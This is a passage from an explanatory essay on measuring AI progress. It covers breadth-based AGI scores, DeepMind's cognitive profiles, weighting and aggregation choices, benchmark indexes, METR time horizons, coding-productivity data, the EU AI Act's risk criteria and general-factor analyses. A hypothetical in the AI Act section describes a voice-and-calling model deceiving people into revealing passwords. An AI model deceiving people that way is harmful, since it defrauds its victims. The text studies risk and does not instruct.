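If the visual and auditory domains are left out and the other eight are rescaled to 100 percent, GPT‑4 scores about 34 percent (27 of 80 points) and GPT‑5 about 59 percent (47 of 80). The gain falls from 30 percentage points to 25. Including vision and hearing therefore made the improvement look somewhat larger, but most of it remains without them.

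These scores also involve a good deal of judgment. The framework specifies kinds of task but has no fixed question set, so people grade a model by hand and may disagree. The lack of fixed questions makes the test harder to train for but less precise. A gap of one or two points in a domain should probably not count for much.

The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed scores for only these two older models in August 2026, so no current model has an official total. Other tests suggest that the unevenness has persisted at a higher level. Wu Jiangfeng (吴绛枫) collected figures for GPT‑6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, in a Chinese article on whether AGI has arrived, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026). The model scored 97.6 percent on very hard mathematics and 72.6 percent on operating a desktop computer, but 59.3 percent on long professional tasks and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench,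 a test modelled on office processes. Percentages on different benchmarks are not on a common scale, so these figures do not form a profile in the psychologists' sense, which would require a comparison with people on every test.

### A profile in place of a total

Google DeepMind proposed such a comparison in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

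The proposed procedure has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, varied in format and difficulty, and checked by an independent party.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education.
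3. For each faculty, testers work out what share of the people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score, so a result at the 5th percentile in learning stays visible even if the system is above the 50th in the other nine faculties. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a serious weakness in any one faculty will prevent a system from doing some real-world tasks that most people can do. They test the whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than the model alone.

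The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of tasks. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues use educated adults in general. A system that translates Gujarati poorly would beat nearly everyone in a general sample of adults in Canada, because few of them know the language, but it would still fall well below the median translator. Either comparison is reasonable, but a percentile means little without a description of the group.

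The profiles in DeepMind's paper are hypothetical because many of the tests do not exist yet. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the company's announcement, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Reasoning was not among them. Nobody can show that a model has improved in a faculty that has no good tests, so today's published scores are probably skewed towards abilities that are easy to test.

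A profile also requires some weighting, because each percentile summarizes many tasks within a faculty and someone has to decide how to combine them. Burnell and colleagues mention simple aggregation and a more sophisticated option, item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. With either method, the reasoning score depends on which tasks are counted as reasoning.

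### How much the weights decide

The main objection to the breadth view is that its result depends on how the domains are weighted, and the ten-domain scores show how much. As a percentage of each domain, GPT‑5's gains over GPT‑4 range from zero in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed to 70 points in on-the-spot reasoning, so the overall gain could fall anywhere in that range. Equal weights give a gain of 30 points, while counting only memory storage gives zero. A supporter of the reasoning view might give half the weight to reasoning and divide the rest equally, which would put GPT‑4 at 15 percent and GPT‑5 at 63, a gain of 48 points.

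Equal weights also involve a judgment about how to divide up the mind. Hendrycks and colleagues treat vision and hearing as separate domains, together worth 20 percent, while Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind count all perception as one of ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed 10 percent. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of the ten, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections, and recommend measuring it separately. Both teams drew on research into human cognition, and both lists are defensible, so that research narrows the choice of abilities but does not settle it.

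The choice of definition can have commercial consequences. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) examined statements by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, after the release of GPT‑6 Astra. Both said that AGI was here without giving a definition, a test or a threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) assessed a stylized claim of this kind, that systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it found that the claim held under definitions based on task performance but not under those based on psychological profiles or efficient learning. One person selected the definitions and did the scoring, so the details are open to dispute. Even so, whoever sets the definition largely decides when anyone can announce success,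 and some of the people proposing definitions sell the systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are one of many possible configurations. They warn that the total could be misleading and recommend publishing the profile with it.

### Whether strengths may offset weaknesses

Besides its weights, an ordinary average assumes that a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another, point for point. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves give an example where this seems wrong. A system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They also compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, which is hard to reconcile with adding up scores for the parts.

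Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed to vary the assumption. The tool is the generalized mean of *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

With *p* = 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. With *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further, it approaches the lowest score. The lower *p* is, the less high scores can offset low ones. A system that scores 50 in each of two domains gets 50 on all three means, while a system that scores 90 in one and 10 in the other has an arithmetic mean of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18.

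Fourati applied this to the ten domain scores, using an earlier total of 58 percent for GPT‑5. GPT‑5's geometric mean was 16 percent, and its harmonic mean rounded to zero. To avoid picking one value of *p*, Fourati averaged the results over all values from −1 to 1. This gave GPT‑5 a score of 24 percent instead of 58, and GPT‑4 a score of 7 percent instead of 27.

The fall is much less informative than it looks. GPT‑5 scored zero on memory storage, and one zero makes a true geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine scores are. Fourati therefore replaced zeros with a small floor, a millionth of full marks. The size of that floor is arbitrary, and it has a large effect. With the domain scores in the table above, GPT‑5's geometric mean comes out as follows:

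| Value used in place of zero | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.0001% (a millionth of full marks) | 15% |
| 0.1% | 31% |
| 1% | 39% |

The result of 15 percent differs slightly from Fourati's 16 because the scores were revised. No memory test could distinguish a system at a millionth of full marks from one at 1 percent, yet using one value instead of the other as the floor changes the result by 24 points. Fourati's averaged measure also depends on the floor, and would be about 36 percent with a floor of 1 percent. The qualitative finding that GPT‑5 had a very uneven profile is correct, but the table already showed it, and the figure of 24 percent adds little.

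Fourati also pointed out that 24 percent was closer than 58 percent to GPT‑5's results on ARC‑AGI‑2, which were between 10 and 18 percent. This is weak support, because ARC‑AGI‑2 results do not measure the same thing as the 24 and 58 percent figures. Frontier models have since passed 95 percent on ARC‑AGI‑2, and that alone does not show that their abilities are now balanced.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a stricter scheme that does not use averages. A system's score for each family of abilities is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and the system must pass a threshold in every family to reach a given level, so strengths cannot offset weaknesses. But a score based only on the weakest domain would show no difference between GPT‑4 and GPT‑5, since both scored zero on memory storage. That makes it a worse record of what changed between 2023 and 2025 than the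 ordinary average.

How far strengths should offset weaknesses in an overall score depends on how jobs combine abilities. Checking a long contract for conflicting clauses takes reading, working memory and reasoning together. If a system handled each of the first two correctly 90 percent of the time and the third 10 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get the whole job right about 8 percent of the time. The ordinary average of the three, 63 percent, would greatly overstate how well the system does this job. A weakness in an ability the job doesn't use, such as judging musical pitch, would not matter. The ordinary average is a fair summary for a large set of separate jobs that each rely mainly on one ability.

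Systems can also sometimes work around a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues describe developers who use a very long context window in place of long-term memory, or a search tool in place of reliable recall. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they mask the underlying problem, since a long context takes a lot of computation and does not scale to weeks of accumulated work. But the workaround may be good enough for a job that takes an afternoon, and a rule that never lets a strength offset a weakness would then understate what the system can do.

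### When an average can rank two models

Some comparisons do not depend on these choices. GPT‑5 scored at least as high as GPT‑4 in all ten domains, so its overall score is at least as high whatever the weights and the value of *p*. On these scores, anyone who judges progress by breadth can conclude with confidence that GPT‑5 was an advance, but not whether the advance was 30 points or 48.

When each of two models is better at something, which one has the higher average can depend on how the abilities are weighted. Suppose one scores 90 on reasoning and 30 on audio, and the other 60 and 80. With equal weights the second is ahead, by 70 to 60. If reasoning counts three times as much as audio, the first is ahead, by 75 to 65. OpenAI's models were in roughly this position in September 2024, when o1‑preview reasoned better than GPT‑4o but could not accept images or files. Ranking the two by an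 average would have required first deciding how much reasoning was worth compared with added features, which is what people wanted to learn from the ranking.

For some purposes, the overall ranking does not matter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published months before *A Definition of AGI*, called the term AGI "not very useful" for policy and recommended watching particular dangerous abilities, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology. It noted that a system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it could not fold clothes.

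## Judging progress by use: work done and risk posed

A property company that wants to find conflicting clauses in its leases has little reason to care whether a new model finds them because it has a longer context window or because it reasons better. On the use view, either kind of gain counts as progress if it changes what people can do with a model, whether the change is helpful or harmful. A feature that nobody can use doesn't count, and neither does a higher score on puzzles that makes no job easier and no attack more likely.

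Supporters of judging progress by use don't have to classify each gain as a feature or as better reasoning, which is hard to do for many of the gains in OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 announcement. Their view also gives a reason for choosing one set of weights over another, which the breadth view lacked. If lawyers spend a tenth of their working time reading long documents, an index for lawyers can give long documents a tenth of the weight. The use-based view can also count both o1‑preview and GPT‑4o as advances without ranking them, because they helped with different work.

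### An index made of jobs

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, is probably the best-known attempt to measure the work models can do with a single number. It combines many benchmark scores, and in 2026 it moved a long way towards judging progress by use.

Version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, from January, averaged ten tests. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* says the company dropped three saturated tests, of general knowledge, competition mathematics and competition coding. It added tests of producing office documents, recalling facts without guessing and solving unpublished physics problems, and kept seven others, including AA‑LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that the top score fell from 73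 to 50. No model had got worse, so scores show progress only within one version of the index.

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) described version 4.1 of its index as a shift towards agentic work. Half the weight now went to three tests in which the model acts as an agent: producing office files (20 percent), working at a command line (16) and handling bank customers' requests (14). AA‑LCR had 6 percent. Version 5.0, in October, removed AA‑LCR and halved the weight of GDP.pdf, a newer test of long documents. The two tests' combined share of the index fell from 15 percent in September to 5 percent.

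Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these weights for version 5.0.1, in use since November:

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA‑Briefcase | Completes tasks from multi-week business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench‑AA | Carries out office processes across simulated business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
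| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal‑Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks at a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal‑Bench‑Science | Completes scientific work at a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA‑Omniscience | Recalls facts (10%) and avoids inventing them (5%) | 15% |
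| General | HLE‑Diamond | Answers expert-level questions | 10% |

The model works as an agent in five of the nine tests, and those five carry 60 percent of the weight. Some of these tests come close to ordinary office work. In AA‑Briefcase, an agent gets a business problem, thousands of source files such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts, and up to 500 turns to produce the finished documents. Other language models then check the results against a list of requirements and compare pairs of submissions for depth of analysis and professional presentation. A model can therefore gain points by laying out a report well, which a client would notice but few people would call a new feature or better reasoning.

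### How far a new feature can move the index

Artificial Analysis calls the index a "primarily text-based, English-language evaluation suite" and measures visual reasoning, speech input and multilingual ability separately. A model's index changes by the weighted sum of the changes in its scores on the nine tests. None of the tests involves sound, so a new audio feature doesn't change the index unless training the model on audio also improves its work on text. In the ten-domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, hearing accounted for 6 of the 30 points GPT‑5 gained.

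Adding a speech test would make only a modest difference. If the test had a weight of 5 percent, the smallest now in use, a model that went from 0 to 60 on it would gain 3 points overall, as much as it would from a 20-point rise on FrontierCode.

Image input can already help a little. Some HLE‑Diamond questions include pictures, AA‑Briefcase agents can view images if the model accepts them, and GDP.pdf includes pictures of the pages. But every model also receives the full extracted text of those pages, so the pictures add only what the text leaves out, such as the shape of a chart. If the pictures raised a model's GDP.pdf score by 20 points, its index would rise by 1. A memory feature would not raise a model's AA‑Briefcase score, even though the projects last weeks, because each task is a separate run and the agent cannot carry over its earlier work.

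These are choices about whose work to measure. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes six further indexes for particular fields, each weighting abilities by how often they appear in that field's tasks. A gain of 10 points on HLE‑Diamond, which these indexes use as their reasoning test, adds 2.5 points to the economics index and nothing to the index for strategy and operations. The office tasks in the operations index also require reasoning, but a separate reasoning score is much less important there.

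None of the six indexes includes a speech test, although doctors and lawyers do much of their work by talking. Someone who judges progress by use should treat this as a gap in the indexes, not as evidence that hearing is worthless. Artificial Analysis is filling some of the gaps with separate tests. In November, it announced one with Google DeepMind for office work on complex visual files (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

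### Measuring work in human hours

An index score of 50 does not tell an employer what a model can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a unit that is easier to interpret. They work at METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their measure, the 50 percent time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it as follows:

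1. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, or estimates how long they would take.
2. The model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's horizon.

The curve has the form P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where P is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply P falls. With a horizon of 4 hours and b = 1, the model succeeds on 20 percent of 16-hour tasks and 80 percent of one-hour tasks, so its horizon at 80 percent reliability is only one hour. These times do not measure how long the model works, which may be a few minutes.

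The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the fifth from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last is from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news report on METR's November update. That update used a new set of tasks, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
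|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT‑5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT‑6 Astra | about a work week | – |

Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. There is little serious doubt about the growth, but the exact figures are uncertain. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the new set are also estimates.

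Equal steps on METR's chart also may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive but hardly affects the recent growth, because beyond 30 minutes the relationship is close to the one METR assumed.

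A more serious limitation is that most of the tasks have answers that a program can check. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none useful. Models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. Faisal notes some progress on the design task, where Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" after every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

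Companies' records of their own work point to a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines coding agents' performance in the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of two-to-four-hour jobs that agents completed without human help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, while the share for four-to-eight-hour jobs rose from 13 to 35 percent. These results suggest a 50 percent horizon of a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Estimated success also varied by the kind of job. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

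*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the two kinds of figure at 80 percent reliability. Faisal gives the horizon as about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google, and estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. These ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR figures from models' scores on a different index, and because staff may sometimes assign jobs that nobody could complete. Even if the ratios are several times too large, a time horizon is a poor forecast of how long an agent can work on real jobs without help. It is a better guide to the direction of change, since success on the longer jobs at OpenAI nearly tripled in seven months.

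### From code to released software

An agent's finished task is only an input to something else. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the effect of AI tools through the stages of software production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI in the adopter's own year might have been using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

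| Stage | Activity compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, while releases rose by 30 percent. MIT Sloan's report on the study quotes a claim that developers now do in minutes what used to take a day. That claim can be true even though releases rose much less than commits.

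Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, merge it and prepare the release, and extra code is of little use without more of that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, this gives:

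output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³]^(−1/3)

If everything starts at 1 and code rises to 2.8, output rises to 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. With code at 2.8, doubling the capacity for human work would raise output to 2.27. On this account, once code has reached 2.8, a model that writes code even better adds almost nothing, while a feature that lets people review changes twice as fast adds a great deal.

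The extra code could also be worth less. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months, and a larger share that attracted hardly any users. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people need time to discover the good ones, and the data are consistent with both.

A release may contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would miss, and the marketplaces do not cover software that companies build for internal use. Developers might also adopt a tool just as they begin a busy project, which would make the effect on coding look too large. To guard against this, the study matches developers on their previous twelve weeks of activity and runs the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The paper dates from May 2026, before the current models came out.

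The human bottleneck is probably a large part of the explanation, since the gains shrink at almost every step towards release. On the use view, the size of the progress therefore depends heavily on where in the chain someone measures it. It looks like a transformation in commits, a moderate improvement in releases and no improvement so far in app use.

### Features in a legal test of risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, such as testing the models for dangers and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate other models, and Annex XIII lists what it must take into account:

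- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used in training
- "the input and output modalities of the model"
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its adaptability to new tasks, "its level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to"
- its impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
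- the number of registered end users

The annex's list includes both features and reasoning. Modalities and tools are features, and the ability to learn new tasks is close to what Chollet wanted to measure. The annex does not weight these criteria, so the Commission has to judge how much each one matters in a given case.

A feature can increase risk without improving a model's reasoning, because it changes what the model can reach. Suppose a model can talk one person in a thousand into revealing a password. If it works only in a chat window, a criminal has to find the victims and pass on every message. If its developer adds a natural voice and a tool for placing calls, the criminal could run 10,000 calls a day and might deceive ten people, even though the model is no more persuasive. Annex XIII gives another example, biological sequences as a type of input or output. A model that can write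 DNA sequences may be more useful in a laboratory than one that can only describe them, even if both reason equally well.

The same features would matter much less on a weaker model, because an AI caller that loses track of the conversation would deceive few people. Testers therefore need to examine the features and the underlying ability together.

### Watching for acceleration

Anthropic uses a composite index to watch for a different danger, that AI will speed up AI development until people can no longer keep up. It describes the index in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' tests and risks. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using item response theory. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of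 them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so its scores cannot be compared with those Epoch AI publishes.

For this purpose, the rate of improvement matters more than the score. If the best models gained 15 points a year on the index and then began to gain 30, the rate would have doubled, and the company would need to find out whether its own AI systems were the cause.

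METR examined this question at Anthropic in the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

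*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fitted a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one, and part of the gain would come from a step that may not recur. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

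The acceleration may also be limited to certain fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers can easily train models. That is a good reason not to treat the index as a measure of general progress. This matters less for Anthropic's purpose, because AI research is largely programming and mathematics, though it also requires the kind of judgment that models lacked on METR's newer tasks.

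An index of this kind would not register the phone-calling tool in the earlier example, because adding the tool changes no benchmark score. Companies and regulators would therefore need a list of features to spot that risk, as well as the index's slope to see the acceleration.

### Price, adoption and product design

The obvious objection to measuring progress by use is that use depends on much more than ability. In June 2026, a task from the Intelligence Index cost an average of $1.78 with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56, and $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 44. A customer with $100 could attempt about 56 tasks with Claude or 2,500 with DeepSeek. The weaker model might well do more of the world's work, and a price cut could immediately increase its use without any change to the model.

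Availability raises the same problem. The highest-scoring model that month, Claude Fable 5, was unavailable when Artificial Analysis published its results. If progress means work done, withdrawing a model reverses progress and bringing it back restores that progress, which seems an odd thing to say about the technology. Product design matters too, since the three generations of coding tools differed in how much they left to the developer as well as in the models behind them.

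Supporters can reply that the view concerns what people could do with a model under stated conditions, including a price and a harness, not how many people use it. Artificial Analysis roughly follows this approach by giving models the same tasks and reporting the cost separately. There is also evidence that ability affects actual use. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects of coding tools changed in step with major model launches, which would be surprising if only price and design mattered.

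The reply works, but extending the use view to possible use makes it a version of the breadth view, with weights that come from jobs and dangers instead of a theory of the mind. That is still an advantage, because people can check how often a task occurs in a job, but not whether hearing should count for a tenth of intelligence.

A measure of risk, though, has to include actual use. A flaw in a model with a hundred million users can do more harm than the same flaw in a model with a thousand, and Annex XIII counts users for that reason. A regulator may also need to know about a price cut, which can attract more users even if it has no bearing on how well the model reasons.

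## One general ability or several

If a single ability explained every test score, the three views of progress would disagree much less. A developer that improved a model's reasoning would also improve its coding, its use of long documents and its office work, and it would hardly matter which of these a tester measured. Psychologists have debated a similar idea about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. Researchers have since applied the psychologists' methods to language models, treating each model as a test-taker.

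### How to find a general factor

Suppose four models take three tests, each with an average score of 50:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Image puzzles | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 30 | −2.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 60 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 60 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 50 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if they rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. To calculate it for mathematics and coding, we multiply each model's distance from the average on one test by its distance on the other. Model A is 30 points below average on both, which gives 900. The four models' products add up to 1,600. Dividing this by 2,000, the largest total possible with scores this spread out, gives a correlation of 0.8. Image puzzles have a correlation of about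 0.55 with each of the other tests.

Principal component analysis summarizes such a table by putting the tests on a common scale and finding the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component. Here its weights are 0.60 for mathematics, 0.60 for coding and 0.52 for image puzzles, and it accounts for 76 percent of the variation in the scores. The second component accounts for another 18 percent. Its weights are 0.37, 0.37 and −0.85, so it is high for models that are better at mathematics and coding than at image puzzles.

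A general factor is a dimension that accounts for much of the variation and gives every test a positive weight. Some researchers look for it with factor analysis, which is related to principal component analysis but sets aside the variation unique to each test. Factor analysis tends to give somewhat lower percentages, so the two methods' figures are not strictly comparable. Neither method identifies a cause. The 76 percent in the example would be the same whether model D had one powerful ability or its developer had trained it harder on everything.

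### Results for language models

The largest early study was Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were near-copies, so they removed the redundant ones, partly by comparing names and sizes, and kept 591. Across 12 tests, a general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 50 percent in people.

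Ilić and Gignac expected the tests to fall into four groups taken from research on human abilities: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. Only one group appeared alongside the general factor, and it mixed reading with knowledge. The reasoning tests did not form a group of their own. This is weaker evidence against a distinct reasoning ability than it seems, because one of those tests, HellaSwag, involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, which is very close to what a language model learns to do in training.

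*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used newer models and harder tests. It analysed scores published by Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. The table gives each benchmark's loading, which is its correlation with the factor. The square of the loading is the share of that benchmark's variation that the factor accounts for, and the ten shares average 75 percent.

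| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Specialist science questions | 0.943 | 89% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.926 | 86% |
| SciCode | Programming for science | 0.922 | 85% |
| AA‑LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 77% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 | 76% |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 0.861 | 74% |
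| Terminal‑Bench | Tasks at a command line | 0.834 | 70% |
| MMLU‑Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 0.825 | 68% |
| τ‑Bench | Handling customers' requests | 0.818 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 0.768 | 59% |

The long-document test correlates with the factor as strongly as competition mathematics does. A model's scores on the other nine tests alone therefore predict fairly well how it handles long documents.

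But all ten tests can be done in text, and a factor can only summarize the tests that go into it. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a classic intelligence test in which the test-taker works out the missing picture in a grid. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Qwen3‑VL, an open-weight model, got 49 percent of the puzzles right, while GPT‑5 got only 28 percent. With just ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result only hints that visual reasoning is a separate ability.

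An earlier study by Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models' scores on 27 tasks and identified three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, which is roughly skill at predicting text. The sample was small for that many tasks. Kearns (2025), who re-examines this research in the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that the three-factor model also fitted the data less well than social scientists normally require. Comprehension had correlations of 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two factors, so even on these results a more general ability could underlie all three.

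### Whether reasoning models weakened the factor

These studies pool models from different periods. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, split models by release date to see whether the general factor had changed. The table shows the share of variation that the first component accounted for on four tests: general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and short programming tasks.

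| Release period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, every ability improved together in 2023 because all the companies used the same method, training larger models on more data. Reasoning models such as o1 then added a second dimension, which separates depth of search (hard mathematics and science) from breadth of recall (general knowledge, school arithmetic and routine code). If this is right, reasoning has been partly independent of other abilities since late 2024, and the choice between the reasoning view and the breadth view matters more than it used to.

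The 64 percent figure is based on only four models. Random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component that explains about 60 percent of the variance on average, because scores from so few models often correlate strongly by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the second dimension is unconfirmed and that the standard significance test can't be applied to so few models.

A comparison with seven models in each period is more reliable. On five tests, the four above plus GPQA Diamond, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance in scores in the year to March 2024 and 77 percent in the following six months. Both figures are too high to be chance. When Krakauer shuffled the later group's scores at random, the first component exceeded 58 percent only one time in twenty.

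Krakauer attributes the fall to companies specializing, but the later models may instead have been closer together in overall quality. The average score rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods. If five tests all correlate equally at *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + 4*r*) ÷ 5 of the variation, so 92 percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.90. Nine-tenths of the variation on each test is then shared, and one-tenth is specific to that test. If the spread in overall quality halves and nothing else changes, the shared part falls to a quarter of its size. The correlation drops to 0.225 ÷ 0.325, or about 0.69, and the first component to 75 percent, even though no model has specialized. Seven models in each group are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

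### Why scores can rise together without one cause

The simplest explanation for a general factor is that later models are better at everything. For example, four old models could score 20 or 30 on mathematics and 20 or 30 on translation, with one model for each combination, and four new models could score 70 or 80 on each test in the same way. Mathematics and translation scores would be uncorrelated within each generation, but their correlation across all eight models would be 0.96.

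Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysing how far each model fell above or below it. On 19 models and five tests, the first component's share of the variance dropped from 90 to 77 percent, and every pair of tests was still positively correlated. Progress over time is therefore only part of the explanation, although a straight line doesn't remove all of it. For example, if scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, those models would lie above the line on several tests.

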